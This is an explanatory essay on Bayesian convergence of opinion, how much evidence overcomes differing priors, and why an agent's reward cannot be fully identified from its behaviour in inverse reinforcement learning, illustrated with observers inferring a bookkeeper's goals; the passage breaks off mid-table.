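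He adds that failure is typical for open-minded observers, in the topological sense of "typical", which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns extending the record by finite blocks. A set of records is meagre if the second player can always keep the finished record out of it, and a property is typical if the records without it form a meagre set. Here the second player can raise and then lower the observer's probability on every turn, so the records on which the observer succeeds form a meagre set.

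Yet every prior gives its own failures a total probability of zero. An observer who worries about them can move a little probability onto those records, but the new prior will fail on infinitely many others. Non-Bayesian methods do no better on these questions, but their users are allowed to admit that the methods could fail, while a Bayesian is not. Belot complains that this restriction forbids "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

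Belot considers two responses to these failures. One is to dismiss them as far-fetched sceptical scenarios. He answers that they are unlike a deceiving demon, because the evidence in this problem eventually excludes every false record. The other is to forbid open-minded priors. He objects that someone watching a moon that may be tumbling chaotically or periodically need not believe that some finite set of observations would decide the question for good.

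In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replies that Belot's argument does not apply to Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The convergence theorems Belot criticises depend on this rule, and without it an observer may coherently doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth.

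Cisewski and colleagues discuss Elga's example of a coin that seems to land heads 10 per cent of the time in every finite run but has a long-run frequency of 90 per cent, or the reverse. They describe it as a coin that is certain to switch its bias at some point, but has probability zero of switching at any particular toss. If an observer who believes this sees a record whose long-run frequency really is 10 per cent, the observer becomes confident that it is 90 per cent. Elga counts this as a failure to converge. Cisewski and colleagues object that the observer is always certain that the switch lies ahead, and so is certain of never seeing such a record.

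Cisewski and colleagues give their own variant, in which the coin looks fair until the switch and no evidence ever moves the observer from even odds between the two frequencies. An observer could think of goal T this way, certain that a theft will come and equally certain that it won't have come by any given date. They accept that convergence fails in the variant, but they consider such priors unreasonable.

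They argue against Belot that topological typicality is a bad standard for priors. In a typical record, the share of heads swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. Someone who thinks a coin is fair is certain that the share tends to one half. The records in which it does so form a meagre set, so this person would count as immodest. A prior that gave every meagre set probability zero would give endless swings probability one, whatever the data. This is a good objection to using typicality as a test, although Belot never states the test in that form. His complaint still holds without that test, because the holder of any prior still treats some of its failures as practically impossible.

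Simon Huttegger answered Belot in 2015 by treating convergence in the limit as an idealisation of learning from long but finite records. An observer who is certain of being right eventually can still think there is a one-in-five chance of being wrong after the next thousand invoices. This kind of modesty is more useful to the firm, which has to decide about the bookkeeper at some finite time.

### Hypotheses that arrive late

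An observer might also respond to an incomplete list by adding to it. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn have proposed rules for doing this. They call such an observer "open-minded", but in a different sense from Belot's. In the simplest version, the observer gives a newly suggested hypothesis a share of the current probability and reduces the probabilities of the others in proportion.

de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, working with Tom Sterkenburg, asks whether such an observer still learns to forecast correctly once the true hypothesis is on the list. If the additions stop at some point, the answer is yes, because the observer is an ordinary Bayesian from then on. If they never stop, the observer can fail. Suppose the bookkeeper rings half the time and this hypothesis is already on the list. Again and again, someone suggests a new hypothesis on which the next call is certain,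 and the observer gives it a probability of 60 per cent. The forecast then keeps returning to at least 60 per cent, however long the record becomes.

Giving the newcomer a small prior and letting the old evidence determine its present probability makes the problem worse if people design hypotheses to fit the record. If the bookkeeper rings half the time, any particular run of twenty calls and missed calls has a probability of about one in a million. A hypothesis written afterwards to predict exactly that run gives it probability 1, so a prior of one in a million is enough to bring the newcomer to about 50 per cent.

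De Heide's remedy is to ignore how well a new hypothesis fits the old data. The observer treats the hypothesis as having predicted the past exactly as well as the observer did, and takes its prior from a limited reserve of probability set aside for hypotheses nobody has yet thought of. Only later evidence can then favour the new hypothesis, and a version of the convergence guarantee holds again. Someone who first thinks of goal T in the eleventh year loses little by ignoring the earlier fit, because ten years of ordinary invoices fit T about as well as they fit A.

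### Simplicity priors over computable goals

A simplicity prior over all computable goals includes from the start every goal that a program can express, so observers who use one never have to add goals later. By the invariance theorem, two observers who use such priors with the same computable choice model satisfy absolute continuity, so polarisation has probability zero for both.

Belot's failures are also less of a threat to these observers. If the bookkeeper's behaviour really comes from a hypothesis on the list, the observer's prior assigns every event at least a fixed positive fraction of its true probability. The observer gives the set of failures probability zero, so its true probability must also be zero, and the observer is justified in being certain of success.

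Even if any two observers eventually agree, a whole community may not agree by a common date. Cisewski and colleagues report results by Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showing that the community's opinions merge together if everyone's prior is a mixture of the same finite set of compatible priors. For larger communities, the guarantee weakens and eventually disappears. With simplicity priors, for any number of years, someone can design a language so biased towards one goal that its user will still disagree with the rest of the community after that time.

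The choice model is a more serious difficulty. Suppose two observers have the same simplicity prior over goals, but one is certain that an accurate bookkeeper rings for 95 per cent of mismatched invoices and the other is certain of 70 per cent. Under goal A they are in the same position as the observers who were certain of 80 and 90 per cent, and their shared prior over goals does not help. They could restore absolute continuity by using a simplicity prior over combinations of goal and computable choice model, so that each observer gives some probability to what the other believes about mistakes.

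### An agent that models its observer

Even a list of all computable behaviour can omit the agent's actual behaviour if the agent is reasoning about the observer. Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963. For any program that forecasts the bookkeeper's next action, a second program can run the first and then choose the action to which it assigned the lower probability. A bookkeeper who knows the auditor's forecasting method could do this by ringing the supplier only when the auditor gives a call a probability below one half.

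The auditor's squared error is then at least a quarter on every invoice, so the total grows without limit. By Solomonoff's bound, the auditor's prior must have given this bookkeeper zero weight. The same argument applies to every computable forecaster, so any auditor who could exist gives zero weight to some computable bookkeepers.

This argument doesn't apply to an idealised auditor who averages over all programs, because no program can compute that average. But suppose the bookkeeper is also an idealised reasoner, and chooses the best response to a similar average over auditors. That response may not be computable, in which case it isn't on the auditor's list and the auditor's prior gives it zero probability. Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem.

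Miller and Sanchirico use a result of John Nachbar's to make this point against Kalai and Lehrer. Players might agree that all strategies come from some countable set, but the best responses to that set may lie outside it. In the version he published in 1997, Nachbar showed that this problem arises in many repeated games. If a set of strategies is rich enough to meet some natural conditions, and the players can learn to predict every strategy in it, then at least one player's best response lies outside the set.

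In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein got around this by building a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of Bayesian players whose priors range over the class itself. These strategies may consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that tells them whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above a given threshold, even if that program consults the oracle too. When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. This blocks Putnam's construction, because a program designed to do the opposite of its own forecast ends up choosing at random, and a forecast of one half is then correct.

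Programs can approximate the oracle but can't compute it exactly. A real auditor therefore can't use the whole class as a list of hypotheses, and remains vulnerable to a bookkeeper who has learned how the audit works.

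## How much behaviour is needed before the prior stops mattering?

If two goals give definite probabilities to each action, an observer can estimate how many actions it takes to overcome a prior. The estimate is the distance in bits between the prior odds and the odds the observer wants to reach, divided by the average number of bits each action moves the odds toward that target.

Take the payments that the bookkeeper posts to the ledger every day. Suppose a bookkeeper with goal A posts a payment correctly with probability 0.99, and a hurried one with goal S does so with probability 0.90. Each payment is independent of the others, and the goal is in fact A. A correct posting gives log₂(0.99/0.90) = 0.138 bits for A. A mistake gives log₂(0.10/0.01) = 3.32 bits for S, so one mistake cancels about 24 correct postings. The average is

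0.99 × 0.138 − 0.01 × 3.32 ≈ 0.103 bits per payment in favour of A.

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two goals' predictions, another name for relative entropy:

D(A‖S) = Σ P(x | A) log₂( P(x | A) / P(x | S) ),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is zero if the goals give every outcome the same probability, and positive otherwise. The number of observations needed is then

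n ≈ (bits of prior to overcome + bits of confidence wanted) / D(A‖S).

An observer who starts at 32 to 1 for S needs 5 bits of evidence to reach even odds and about 10 more to reach 1,000 to 1 for A. At 0.103 bits per payment, that takes about 146 payments. An observer who starts at 2^20 to 1 for S, roughly a million to one, has 20 bits to overcome and needs about 291 payments to reach the same odds for A. The second observer's prior odds are more than 30,000 times as lopsided, but they need to see only about twice as many payments.

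These figures are averages, and a few mistakes can change them a lot. If the bookkeeper makes no mistakes, the first observer reaches odds of 1,000 to 1 after 109 payments. Allowing for mistakes, the chance that the observer has reached those odds is only about 57 per cent after 146 payments, and it takes about 235 payments for that chance to exceed 95 per cent.

The choice of evidence matters more. The mismatched invoices in the earlier example give about 1.9 bits each, so the two observers would need about 8 and 16 of them. The divergence also depends on which goal is true. A bookkeeper with goal S reveals 0.208 bits per payment, twice as much as one with goal A, because mistakes are so informative. Ordinary payments have zero divergence between A and T, so no number of them can distinguish those two goals.

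### The gap that doesn't close

Both observers add the same number of bits to their log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so the initial 15-bit gap between them remains after 291 payments, or after a million. Their probabilities converge only because both approach 1. The table shows how the two observers' beliefs change as evidence comes in at its average rate.

| Payments | First observer's probability for A | Second observer's probability for A | Difference |
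|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.0001% | 3.0 points |
| 121 | 99.4% | 0.5% | 98.9 points |
| 146 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 96.8 points |
| 180 | 100.0% | 26.4% | 73.6 points |
| 291 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

At the start, both observers think goal S is very likely, so they seem to agree. After 120 payments, they disagree almost completely, though they have seen the same ledger and interpreted it in the same way. Someone who checked on them then might conclude that the evidence was increasing their disagreement.

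Pruss (2012), in *Priors don't wash out*, calls the usual account of priors "false or at least deeply misleading" for this reason. In his example, Sam starts with a probability of 0.1 for some claim and Jennifer with 0.9. When shared evidence has brought Sam to 0.999, Jennifer is at 0.999988. These probabilities are close, but Sam's probability that the claim is false is still 81 times Jennifer's. In natural logarithms, their log-odds differ by about 4.39 however much evidence they share.

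A commenter replied that the simplest measure of disagreement, the difference between the two probabilities, does go to zero. Pruss answered that this is a poor measure, since the step from 0.95 to certainty is much bigger than the step from 0.50 to 0.55. He added that by this measure the priors wash out only once the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, which may not happen even with a lot of evidence.

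Which measure is better depends on what the observers have to decide. Sam and Jennifer would both accept an even bet that the claim is true. But Sam would pay up to £1,000 for insurance that pays £1 million if the claim is false, while Jennifer would pay up to about £12. Their priors no longer affect whether they take the bet, but still account for nearly all of the difference in what they would pay for the insurance.

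### Why a limit gives no date

The convergence theorems put no limit on how much evidence observers may need before they agree. As the same commenter pointed out, for any number of bits of shared evidence, someone can specify priors that the evidence won't overcome. Ten thousand payments supply about 1,029 bits of evidence against S. An observer who starts at 2^1,100 to 1 for S meets the conditions for convergence, but still favours S by about 70 bits after those payments.

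Lin's *Convergence to the Truth* distinguishes uniform from pointwise convergence. Under uniform convergence, the same amount of evidence is enough in every world the observer considers possible. Under pointwise convergence, some amount is enough in each world, but that amount may vary across worlds with no upper limit.

Lin's example is the question of whether all ravens are black, on the assumption that any non-black raven would turn up eventually. No method converges uniformly on the answer, because the first non-black raven could always be the next one. Someone who answers "yes" until a non-black raven appears converges pointwise, but so does someone who gives perverse answers for the first million ravens and sensible ones afterwards.

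Bayesians can be just as slow. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 1 per cent to all ravens being black and 99 per cent to the first white raven being the 10,001st. Seeing ten thousand black ravens changes neither probability. If the next raven is also black, the observer becomes certain that all ravens are black. This observer converges to the truth in both of the worlds they consider possible, but only on seeing the 10,001st raven.

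So if someone worries that the bookkeeper's observers will still disagree when the firm has to decide, they need a short-run theorem rather than a long-run one. A short-run theorem limits how far apart observers can be after a given amount of evidence.

### Stable estimation

In a 1963 article that introduced psychologists to Bayesian statistics, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage described a short-run result, the principle of stable estimation. It specifies when an observer can replace their actual prior with a uniform one and get nearly the same posterior. It applies to an unknown quantity, such as a bookkeeper's error rate, over which the observer has a smooth prior.

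According to the textbook section *Locally uniform priors*, the prior has almost no effect if it changes little over the region where the likelihood is appreciable and does not take very large values outside that region. The posterior is then approximately the likelihood, rescaled to add up to 1.

A short calculation shows how good the approximation is. Call the region R. Suppose the prior density lies between c and (1 + β)c inside R and never exceeds Kc outside it. Suppose also that the total likelihood outside R is at most α times the total inside. Then:

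- The posterior odds that the true value lies outside R are at most K × α.
- Given that the value lies in R, the posterior density is within a factor of 1 + β of what a uniform prior would give.

Neither statement involves a limit, and an observer can calculate α, β and K from their own prior and the ledger they have.

Suppose the bookkeeper has posted 1,000 payments, ten of them wrongly. Before seeing them, one observer had a uniform prior over all error rates from 0 to 1, and expected half the payments to be wrong. Another had a prior density proportional to (1 − r)^8 for an error rate r, and expected one in ten to be wrong. Their expected error rates are now 1.10 and 1.09 per cent. They nearly agree because nearly all the likelihood lies between 0.3 and 2.5 per cent, and the second observer's prior density falls by only about a sixth over that range. The second prior is the same as a uniform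 prior updated on eight correct payments, which is little evidence compared with 1,000 payments.

Goals A and S are separate hypotheses, so an observer choosing between them doesn't have a smooth prior. The first bound still applies if R contains only goal A. K is then the prior odds for S, and α is the likelihood ratio for S against A. For the observer who starts at 2^20 to 1, K × α falls below one in a thousand only when α falls below about 2^(−30), which takes 30 bits of evidence, the same 291 payments as before. Stable estimation therefore gives quick agreement about the error rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of payments needed to overcome a strong prior for one goal.

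### Convergence as a rule for choosing priors

Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, uses the long run differently, to restrict the prior itself. Bayes' rule connects an observer's later opinions to their earlier ones, so any requirement on the later opinions also limits which priors are acceptable. Lin compares this to a seesaw, where holding one end limits the movement of the other. He proposes that an observer's opinions ought to converge to the truth in every world the observer considers possible, and he treats this as a basic norm that need not be derived from other rules.

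The ravens show how the norm restricts a prior. Let p* be the prior probability that all ravens are black, and pₖ the probability that the first white one is the k-th. After n black ravens, the probability that all are black is

p* / (1 − p₁ − p₂ − … − pₙ).

This tends to 1 only if p* and all the pₖ add up to 1, so convergence requires countable additivity, at least in this problem. Elga's defence of humble Bayesians works only if they are free to reject countable additivity, and someone who accepts Lin's norm can't reject it here.

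The norm also constrains how observers weigh simplicity. In 1998 Diaconis and Freedman studied observers who fit an unknown curve to noisy points. Their simplest curves are step functions, grouped so that class k contains those on 2^k equal intervals and complexity grows with k. Suppose an observer's prior is countably additive and spreads some probability over every part of each class. For the posterior to concentrate around the true curve, whatever it is, the prior probability of class k must fall faster than 1/2^k, and even faster than 1/k!. Lin regards this as a form of Ockham's razor. He argues that Bayesians who require only coherence can't derive it, and that those who want priors as flat as possible have to violate it.

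Lin answers the old complaint that we are all dead in the long run by treating an enormous body of data as a thought experiment, like the philosopher's brain in a vat. Someone who had seen a vast number of ravens, all black, ought to be confident that all ravens are black. Nobody will ever see that many, but this judgement, combined with Bayes' rule, restricts what a person may think today. Lin also warns against assuming that a result about the limit applies to the sample one actually has.

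This is a reasonable defence of convergence as a norm, but it doesn't help with the bookkeeper. The norm restricts how a prior behaves over an infinite list of hypotheses. When the only hypotheses are goals A and S, it rules out only priors that give the true goal a probability of zero, so it allows prior odds of both 32 to 1 and 2^20 to 1. It also allows the prior of the observer who expected the 10,001st raven to be white.

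For methods that give a plain answer instead of a probability, Lin also considers a stricter standard, under which a method that has reached the true answer must never change it. Suppose someone who is asked whether all ravens are black answers "no" after seeing ten black ones. To converge if all ravens are black, they must eventually switch to "yes", say after fifty. But if the sixtieth raven is white, they switched from a true answer to a false one. The stricter standard therefore forbids such perverse answers even at the start. It still sets no deadline for reaching the truth, since a person can meet it while suspending judgement for the first million ravens.

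### Priors hundreds of bits apart

Kolmogorov expected complexity measured in different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits. If two observers' languages differ by up to 300 bits, their prior odds could be almost 600 bits apart. At 0.103 bits per payment, closing that gap takes about 5,800 extra payments, or about six months of work for a bookkeeper who posts fifty a day. The number of payments needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so even a factor of 2^600 can be overcome when the goals lead to different behaviour in everyday work. It would take far too long if telling evidence arrived only once in several years.

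Small doubts about the record can also limit how many bits it supplies. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a colleague corrects a hasty bookkeeper's entries, so that the ledger looks as it would under goal A. Any ledger is then at least a millionth as probable under S as under A, so the likelihood ratio in favour of A can never exceed a million. An observer who starts at 2^20 to 1 for S won't reach even odds, however many payments they see. The six-month calculation assumed that both observers trusted the ledger and the error rates almost completely.

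Observers who share a natural language may start much closer together. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, describing goal A as "keep the accounts correct" takes about 25 bits and describing goal S as "finish quickly" takes about 14, so the prior favours S by 11 bits. An observer who instead describes A as "be accurate" needs only about 11 bits for it, so that observer's prior favours A by 3. The two priors are 14 bits apart, which is equivalent to the evidence from about 136 payments.

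But the gap is this small only if both observers count no bits for the meanings of the words. An observer who spells out what makes accounts correct adds about 2,000 bits for each page of rules, and each page takes over 19,000 further payments to offset. English speakers also share any bias that English has. If that bias made the true goal look 300 bits too complex, both observers would need about 2,900 extra payments to correct the error, and for most of that time they would agree on the wrong goal.

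## Does agreement about what the agent will do bring agreement about its goal?

Goal A, "keep the accounts correct", could cover several goals. One bookkeeper might enjoy checking entries, while another finds checking dull but likes the accounts to be in order. Suppose two observers want to know which kind of bookkeeper they are watching, and conditions are as favourable as possible. They know the choice model, the environment stays the same, and they see what the bookkeeper does many times in each of its states.

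Let R₁ and R₂ be two reward functions that predict the same behaviour in this environment. Then

P(D | R₁) = P(D | R₂) for every possible record D, and therefore

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂).

Nothing the agent does in this environment can distinguish R₁ from R₂, so each observer keeps their prior odds between them forever. Goals A and T also predict the same entries for years, but an unguarded transfer could still distinguish them.

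### Three bookkeepers who behave alike

Suppose each week begins with the accounts either in order or in disorder, and the bookkeeper then either checks the entries or skips the check. Checking always leaves the accounts in order for the next week, and skipping leaves them in disorder. The bookkeeper values a reward next week at 0.9 times the same reward now. The observers find that the bookkeeper checks 90 per cent of the time in either state.

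The table gives the weekly rewards under three goals that fit this behaviour.

| Goal | In order, check | In order, skip | In disorder, check | In disorder, skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Order | 2.44 | 2.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue | 1.90 | −3.00 | 4.90 | 0 |

With the checking goal, the bookkeeper gets 2.20 for each check and doesn't care about the state of the accounts. With the order goal, the bookkeeper gets nothing for checking, but a check now brings 2.44 next week, which is worth 2.20 today. With the rescue goal, the bookkeeper most enjoys putting disordered accounts right. Doing so earns 4.90, but the next week then starts with the accounts in order, which is worth 3.00 less to this bookkeeper than starting in disorder. That loss is 2.70 after discounting, so checking is again worth 2.20 more than skipping. The same calculation also gives 2.20 when the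 accounts are already in order.

For a noisy optimiser with α = 1, an advantage of 2.20 makes checking nine times as probable as skipping, so all three goals predict checks in 90 per cent of weeks. If one observer starts at 8 to 1 for the checking goal over the order goal, and another starts at 8 to 1 for the order goal over the checking goal, they will still have the same odds after a million weeks, even though they agree on every forecast.

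### A reward for every value function

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) completely describes the infinite family to which these three goals belong. In its choice model, the agent receives its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, weighted by a number λ. The agent's best policy (its probabilities for each action in each state) has the noisy-optimiser form, with 1/λ in place of α. The only difference from the earlier formula is that the agent expects to keep acting noisily.

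Write π(a | s) for the policy and v(s) for the value of a state, meaning the total discounted reward and bonus the agent expects from there on. The noisy-optimiser formula says that λ log π(a | s) is the value of taking action a minus the value of being in state s. Solving for the immediate reward gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Cao and his co-authors prove that v can be any function whatever. If the policy gives every action a positive probability, then for each choice of v exactly one reward function has v as its value function and π as its best policy.

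To prove this, suppose the reward f has some other value function V, and let g = (V − v)/λ. Substituting f into the equation for V gives

exp g(s) = Σ π(a | s) exp( γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′) ).

The right side is an average, so it can't exceed exp(γ × the largest value of g). In the state where g is largest, the largest value is therefore at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the largest value can't be positive. The same argument in the state where g is smallest shows that the smallest value can't be negative, so g is zero everywhere and V equals v.

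With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n of the reward numbers remain free. In the bookkeeper example there are four rewards, and the observers learn two numbers, the rate of checking in each state. One of the two free numbers is a constant added to all the rewards, which doesn't change behaviour. The policy also gives no information about the other, which is how much more the bookkeeper values starting a week with the accounts in order than in disorder. This difference is 0 for the checking goal, 2.44 for the order goal and −3.00 for the rescue goal.

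### Paying now or later

The order goal pays for a check a week later than the checking goal does, with interest. This is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Over a whole history, the amount the agent gains on arriving in a state cancels the amount it pays on leaving, and only −Φ(first state) remains. Every history from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same total, and no choice changes.

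The checking goal becomes the order goal if Φ is −2.44 when the accounts are in order and 0 when they are in disorder. The bookkeeper then loses 2.20 whenever the accounts come into order, which cancels the reward for the check, and receives 2.44 for starting the next week with them in order. Changing v in Cao's formula has the same effect as shaping with Φ equal to minus the change in v.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) let the reward depend on both an action and its outcome. This adds a second kind of ambiguity, which they call redistribution. If a check could leave the accounts either in order or in disorder, the observers could raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for the other, and the bookkeeper would act the same as long as the average stayed the same. If an outcome never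 follows an action, the reward for that combination can be any number. They prove that a noisy optimiser's policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution.

### What other evidence leaves open

A perfect optimiser's behaviour reveals even less about its goal. Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. The behaviour also doesn't determine the scale of the reward. If a perfectly optimising bookkeeper checks every week, the payment for a check could be 2.20 or 0.01. A noisy optimiser with α = 1 would check only about half the time for 0.01, so how often it misses a check indicates how large the payment is.

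Observers can gather evidence against a constant reward if they assume that an indifferent bookkeeper chooses at random. A constant reward then predicts a check only half the time, so each check is one bit of evidence against it relative to a reward that predicts a check every week. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the popular example of a constant reward gives the false impression that no reward can ever be identified.

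Observers might also learn from comparisons, by asking the bookkeeper which of two histories is better. The table gives some of the results that Skalse and colleagues prove for unlimited data of each kind.

| What the observers learn | What stays open |
|---|---|
| A noisy optimiser's choices in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| All the best actions of a perfect optimiser in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
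| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for moves that can't be reached |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole histories | The same, and the scale of the rewards |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of histories | Only rewards for impossible moves |

Fragments can be as short as one week. A bookkeeper could be asked to compare a week of checking with a week of skipping, with the accounts in order in both. One with the checking goal prefers the week of checking by 2.20, and one with the order goal is indifferent. Comparing whole histories that start in the same state doesn't distinguish the two goals, because shaping changes all their totals by the same amount.

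Noisy answers are again more informative than perfect ones. Error-free answers show only which option is better, but if people choose the worse option more often when the options are close in value, an observer can also infer the size of the difference from the error rate. Skalse and his co-authors stress that this requires the errors to follow the assumed formula exactly and the observer to ask the same question many times.

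### Certain of the class

Some papers offer guarantees that a Bayesian observer will learn an agent's reward. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves one for a method that estimates the likelihood from the records of other agents whose rewards the observer already knows, such as clinicians whose notes state what each treatment was for. As these records and those of the observed agent grow without limit, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on rewards whose predictions are as close as one likes to those of the true reward.

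For this the prior must give positive probability to rewards that predict almost as the true one does, however strictly one defines "almost". The theorem is about the equivalence class as a whole, and gives no rate of convergence. Inside the class the odds never move, so the final probability of each goal in it is

P(R) / P(class),

its share of the prior probability that the class had at the start.

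Suppose the first observer gives the checking goal a probability of 0.40 and the order goal 0.05, and the second gives them 0.05 and 0.40. Both spread the remaining 0.55 over goals that predict other behaviour. As the record grows, both rule out those other goals, and the checking goal's probability rises to 0.89 for the first observer and 0.11 for the second. They started 35 percentage points apart and end up 78 points apart. Both are now correctly certain that the goal is one of these two, but further evidence will not bring them closer because the two goals predict the same behaviour.

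An experiment in the same paper had a similar outcome. In a simulated grid of 25 squares with a reward in one corner, the average of the posterior gave wrong rewards for some squares, but an agent following it would still have gone to the corner with the reward. Mandyam and colleagues count this as a success because the inferred reward is in the same class as the true one. Their other tests measure how much true reward an agent would lose by acting on the inferred reward. A goal that leads to the same best behaviour as the true goal gets a perfect score, so these tests can't show whether the method has found the agent's own goal.

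### When the observers can find a single goal

Observers can narrow the class by agreeing on an assumption beforehand. If both are sure that the bookkeeper's reward depends only on the state of the accounts, only the order goal is left, apart from an added constant. Cao and his co-authors give exact conditions under which this assumption determines the reward. They point out that many methods tacitly assume the agent ignores the future, which amounts to making v constant. In the bookkeeper example, that assumption leaves only the checking goal. Two observers who make different assumptions will therefore infer different goals from the same policy, and both will be certain.

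*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proposes a general rule of this kind, a normalisation that selects one reward from each class. The rule gives a definite answer for any policy in which every action has a nonzero probability. If the agent doesn't choose as the model assumes, the selected reward may not be the agent's own.

A known end date can reveal more about the goal, because it changes the behaviour itself. Suppose the bookkeeper has a one-year contract and gets nothing from the accounts after it ends. In every week before the last, the probability of a check is 90 per cent under all three goals. In the final week, it falls to 50 per cent under the order goal, because a check no longer brings any reward. It stays at 90 per cent under the checking goal and rises to 99 per cent under the rescue goal.

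Kim and colleagues prove general conditions under which this works. They assume a noisy optimiser, a fixed starting point, and actions whose outcomes are certain. They also assume that the agent can get from any combination of state and action to any other. The observers can then determine the reward up to a constant if the agent has enough time before the end and no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop it can travel. A single situation that the agent can repeat immediately, such as checking accounts that are already in order, is enough to meet the condition on loops. For a study of mice in a maze, they therefore recommend letting the mouse stay where it is.

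The condition fails, for example, if the bookkeeper has to alternate between purchase weeks and sales weeks. Adding 1 to every reward in purchase weeks and subtracting 1/γ in the sales weeks that follow doesn't change any of the bookkeeper's choices. Uncertain outcomes can also prevent observers from identifying the rewards. In an example from Kim and his co-authors, the next state is random whatever the agent does, so an agent that loves one state behaves just like an agent that is indifferent to all of them. Likewise, a bookkeeper can't affect the weather, so the records won't show how much he or she likes sunshine.

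Even where the condition holds, the observers have to see several contracts end. If the order goal is true, the final week of a contract gives on average about 0.74 bits of evidence against the checking goal, so an observer who starts at 8 to 1 for the checking goal needs about four contracts to reach even odds. The observers must also rule out rewards that change with the date, because a bookkeeper who likes checking until the last week and then stops caring behaves exactly like one with the order goal.

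### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observers want to use the inferred goal for. Skalse and colleagues call the ambiguity tolerable if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the observers' question. If the firm only wants to forecast how often the bookkeeper will check under present conditions, it can tolerate all the ambiguity between the three goals.

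Suppose instead that the firm installs software that puts the accounts in order every week, whether or not the bookkeeper checks. When the accounts start in order, a bookkeeper with the checking goal still checks 90 per cent of the time, one with the order goal 50 per cent, and one with the rescue goal 99 per cent. Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of forecasting models, which Cao and his co-authors cite as a reason for wanting to know the agent's specific reward.

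Potential shaping alone would have been harmless here, since Ng, Harada and Russell proved that it preserves the best policies in every environment. The shaped checking goal still gives a reward of 2.20 for each check, but it subtracts 2.20 whenever the accounts come into order. With the software, the accounts also come into order when the bookkeeper skips the check, so the subtraction applies either way and checking keeps its advantage. The order goal contains neither the reward for checking nor the subtraction. The two goals differ only in the rewards for outcomes that used to be impossible, such as skipping the check and finding the accounts in order. That difference is a redistribution, which became harmful when the software made this outcome possible.

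Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a perfect optimiser that has a lasting reward θ and faces many tasks. Each task has its own environment and adds its own reward R, so the agent maximises θ + R. They prove that, when rewards depend only on the state, two lasting rewards θ and θ′ lead to the same optimal behaviour in every task if and only if they differ by a constant.

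Adding a constant to θ doesn't change which policies are optimal, because it adds the same amount to the value of every policy. Now suppose θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, and the task reward is R = −θ′. An agent with θ′ then gets a total reward of zero in every state. An agent with θ gets θ − θ′, which isn't constant, so some state i is worse for it than some state j. Suppose the agent starts in i and can either stay there or move to j permanently. An agent with θ must move to act optimally, while either choice is optimal for an agent with θ′.

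Doubling a reward can therefore change what an agent does once other rewards are available. Consider two perfect optimisers, one who gets 2.44 for each week the accounts are in order and one who gets 4.88. Both check every week, and no observer could tell them apart using records of their ordinary work. If a supplier offers each of them 3.00 for every week the accounts are in disorder, the first accepts and the second refuses.

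## What if the observer does not know how rational the agent is?

The observers in the last section knew the bookkeeper's choice model, so they could narrow the goal down to one equivalence class. Suppose they don't know how well the bookkeeper turns a goal into actions. The ledger shows that the bookkeeper rings the supplier about every mismatched invoice from Monday morning to Friday lunchtime, but on Friday afternoons books the figure without ringing. The bookkeeper may want correct accounts but be too tired by then to look after them, in which case the Friday entries are mistakes. Or the bookkeeper may stop caring about the accounts once the weekend is near, which would make the entries evidence about the goal.

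Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann analysed this problem in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. It contains all of the agent's skill, biases and lapses, so it is a choice model that the observer has to infer along with the goal. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

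π = p(R).

A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if applying p to R gives the agent's policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that haven't arisen. Any remaining ambiguity is therefore not due to a lack of data.

Their no-free-lunch result is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove it, pick any reward and let p be a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π. A Bayesian observer needs the probability of the policy given the reward, which is

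P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

summed over all planners. Without a prior over planners, this probability is undefined, and the behaviour tells the observer nothing about R.

### Five explanations of one ledger

The table gives five pairs that fit the bookkeeper's behaviour exactly. The last column shows what someone who believed each pair would do to help the bookkeeper.

| Pair | What the bookkeeper wants | How the bookkeeper chooses | What would help |
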